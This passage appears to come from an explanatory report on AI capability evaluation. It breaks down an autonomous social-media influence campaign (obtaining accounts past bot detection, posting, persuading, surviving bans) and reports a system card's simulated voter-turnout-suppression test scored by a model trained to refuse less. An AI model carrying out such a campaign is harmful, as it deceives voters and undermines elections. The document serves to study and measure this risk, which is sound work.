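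| Get accounts | Phone numbers or other proof of identity, and a way through bot detection | Very little | Trials on realistic copies of sign-up checks, and again with accounts supplied |
| Publish posts | Coding, or skill with a screen or ready-made tools | The coding route only | Trials with a screen and with ready-made tools |
| Influence readers | Persuasion | Nothing directly | Experiments with volunteers on harmless topics |
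| Continue after platforms ban accounts | New accounts and judgement | Very little | A simulation with bans |
| Measure the effect and adjust | Data analysis and judgement | Much of the analysis | Experts grade its conclusions from misleading data |

An agent with a low coding score would be less likely to be able to build its own software for running the accounts. But it could still post through a browser or with commercial scheduling software, so the score would not rule out the campaign. An agent with a high score would be more likely to succeed at the publishing and analysis steps, but the score would be little evidence of how well it could handle accounts or persuasion.

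Anthropic tests for nearly this threat. Its system card describes simulated social media platforms where the agent has tools to get accounts, post and track results, but faces bans and limits on how often it can post. The researchers used a version of Mythos 5.1 with less training to refuse harmful requests, so that refusals would not hide its abilities. Its median score was 29.5 out of 32 for a campaign to reduce voter turnout, compared with 24 for Mythos 5.

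That score was in the range Anthropic associates with its higher tier of risk from manipulation, but the company called the result inconclusive. The model had scored close to the maximum, so the test could no longer distinguish between strong models. Claude simulated the people the model was trying to influence. The tools for getting accounts were simulated too, so the test could not show whether the agent would get accounts on a real platform.

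Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with volunteers provide some of the missing evidence, but the AI systems in them argued openly. Evaluators would still need to know how well an agent persuades people who think it is human, and whether the effect lasts until polling day.

Suppose the evaluators estimated from further tests that the agent had a 5% chance of getting and replacing enough accounts by itself, and a 60% chance of completing all the other steps if it had them. Its chance of success would be 3% alone and 60% with a person supplying the accounts. The evaluators should report both figures. If the platforms later tightened their sign-up checks, the 3% would fall, but the 60% would stay the same as long as someone could still supply the accounts.
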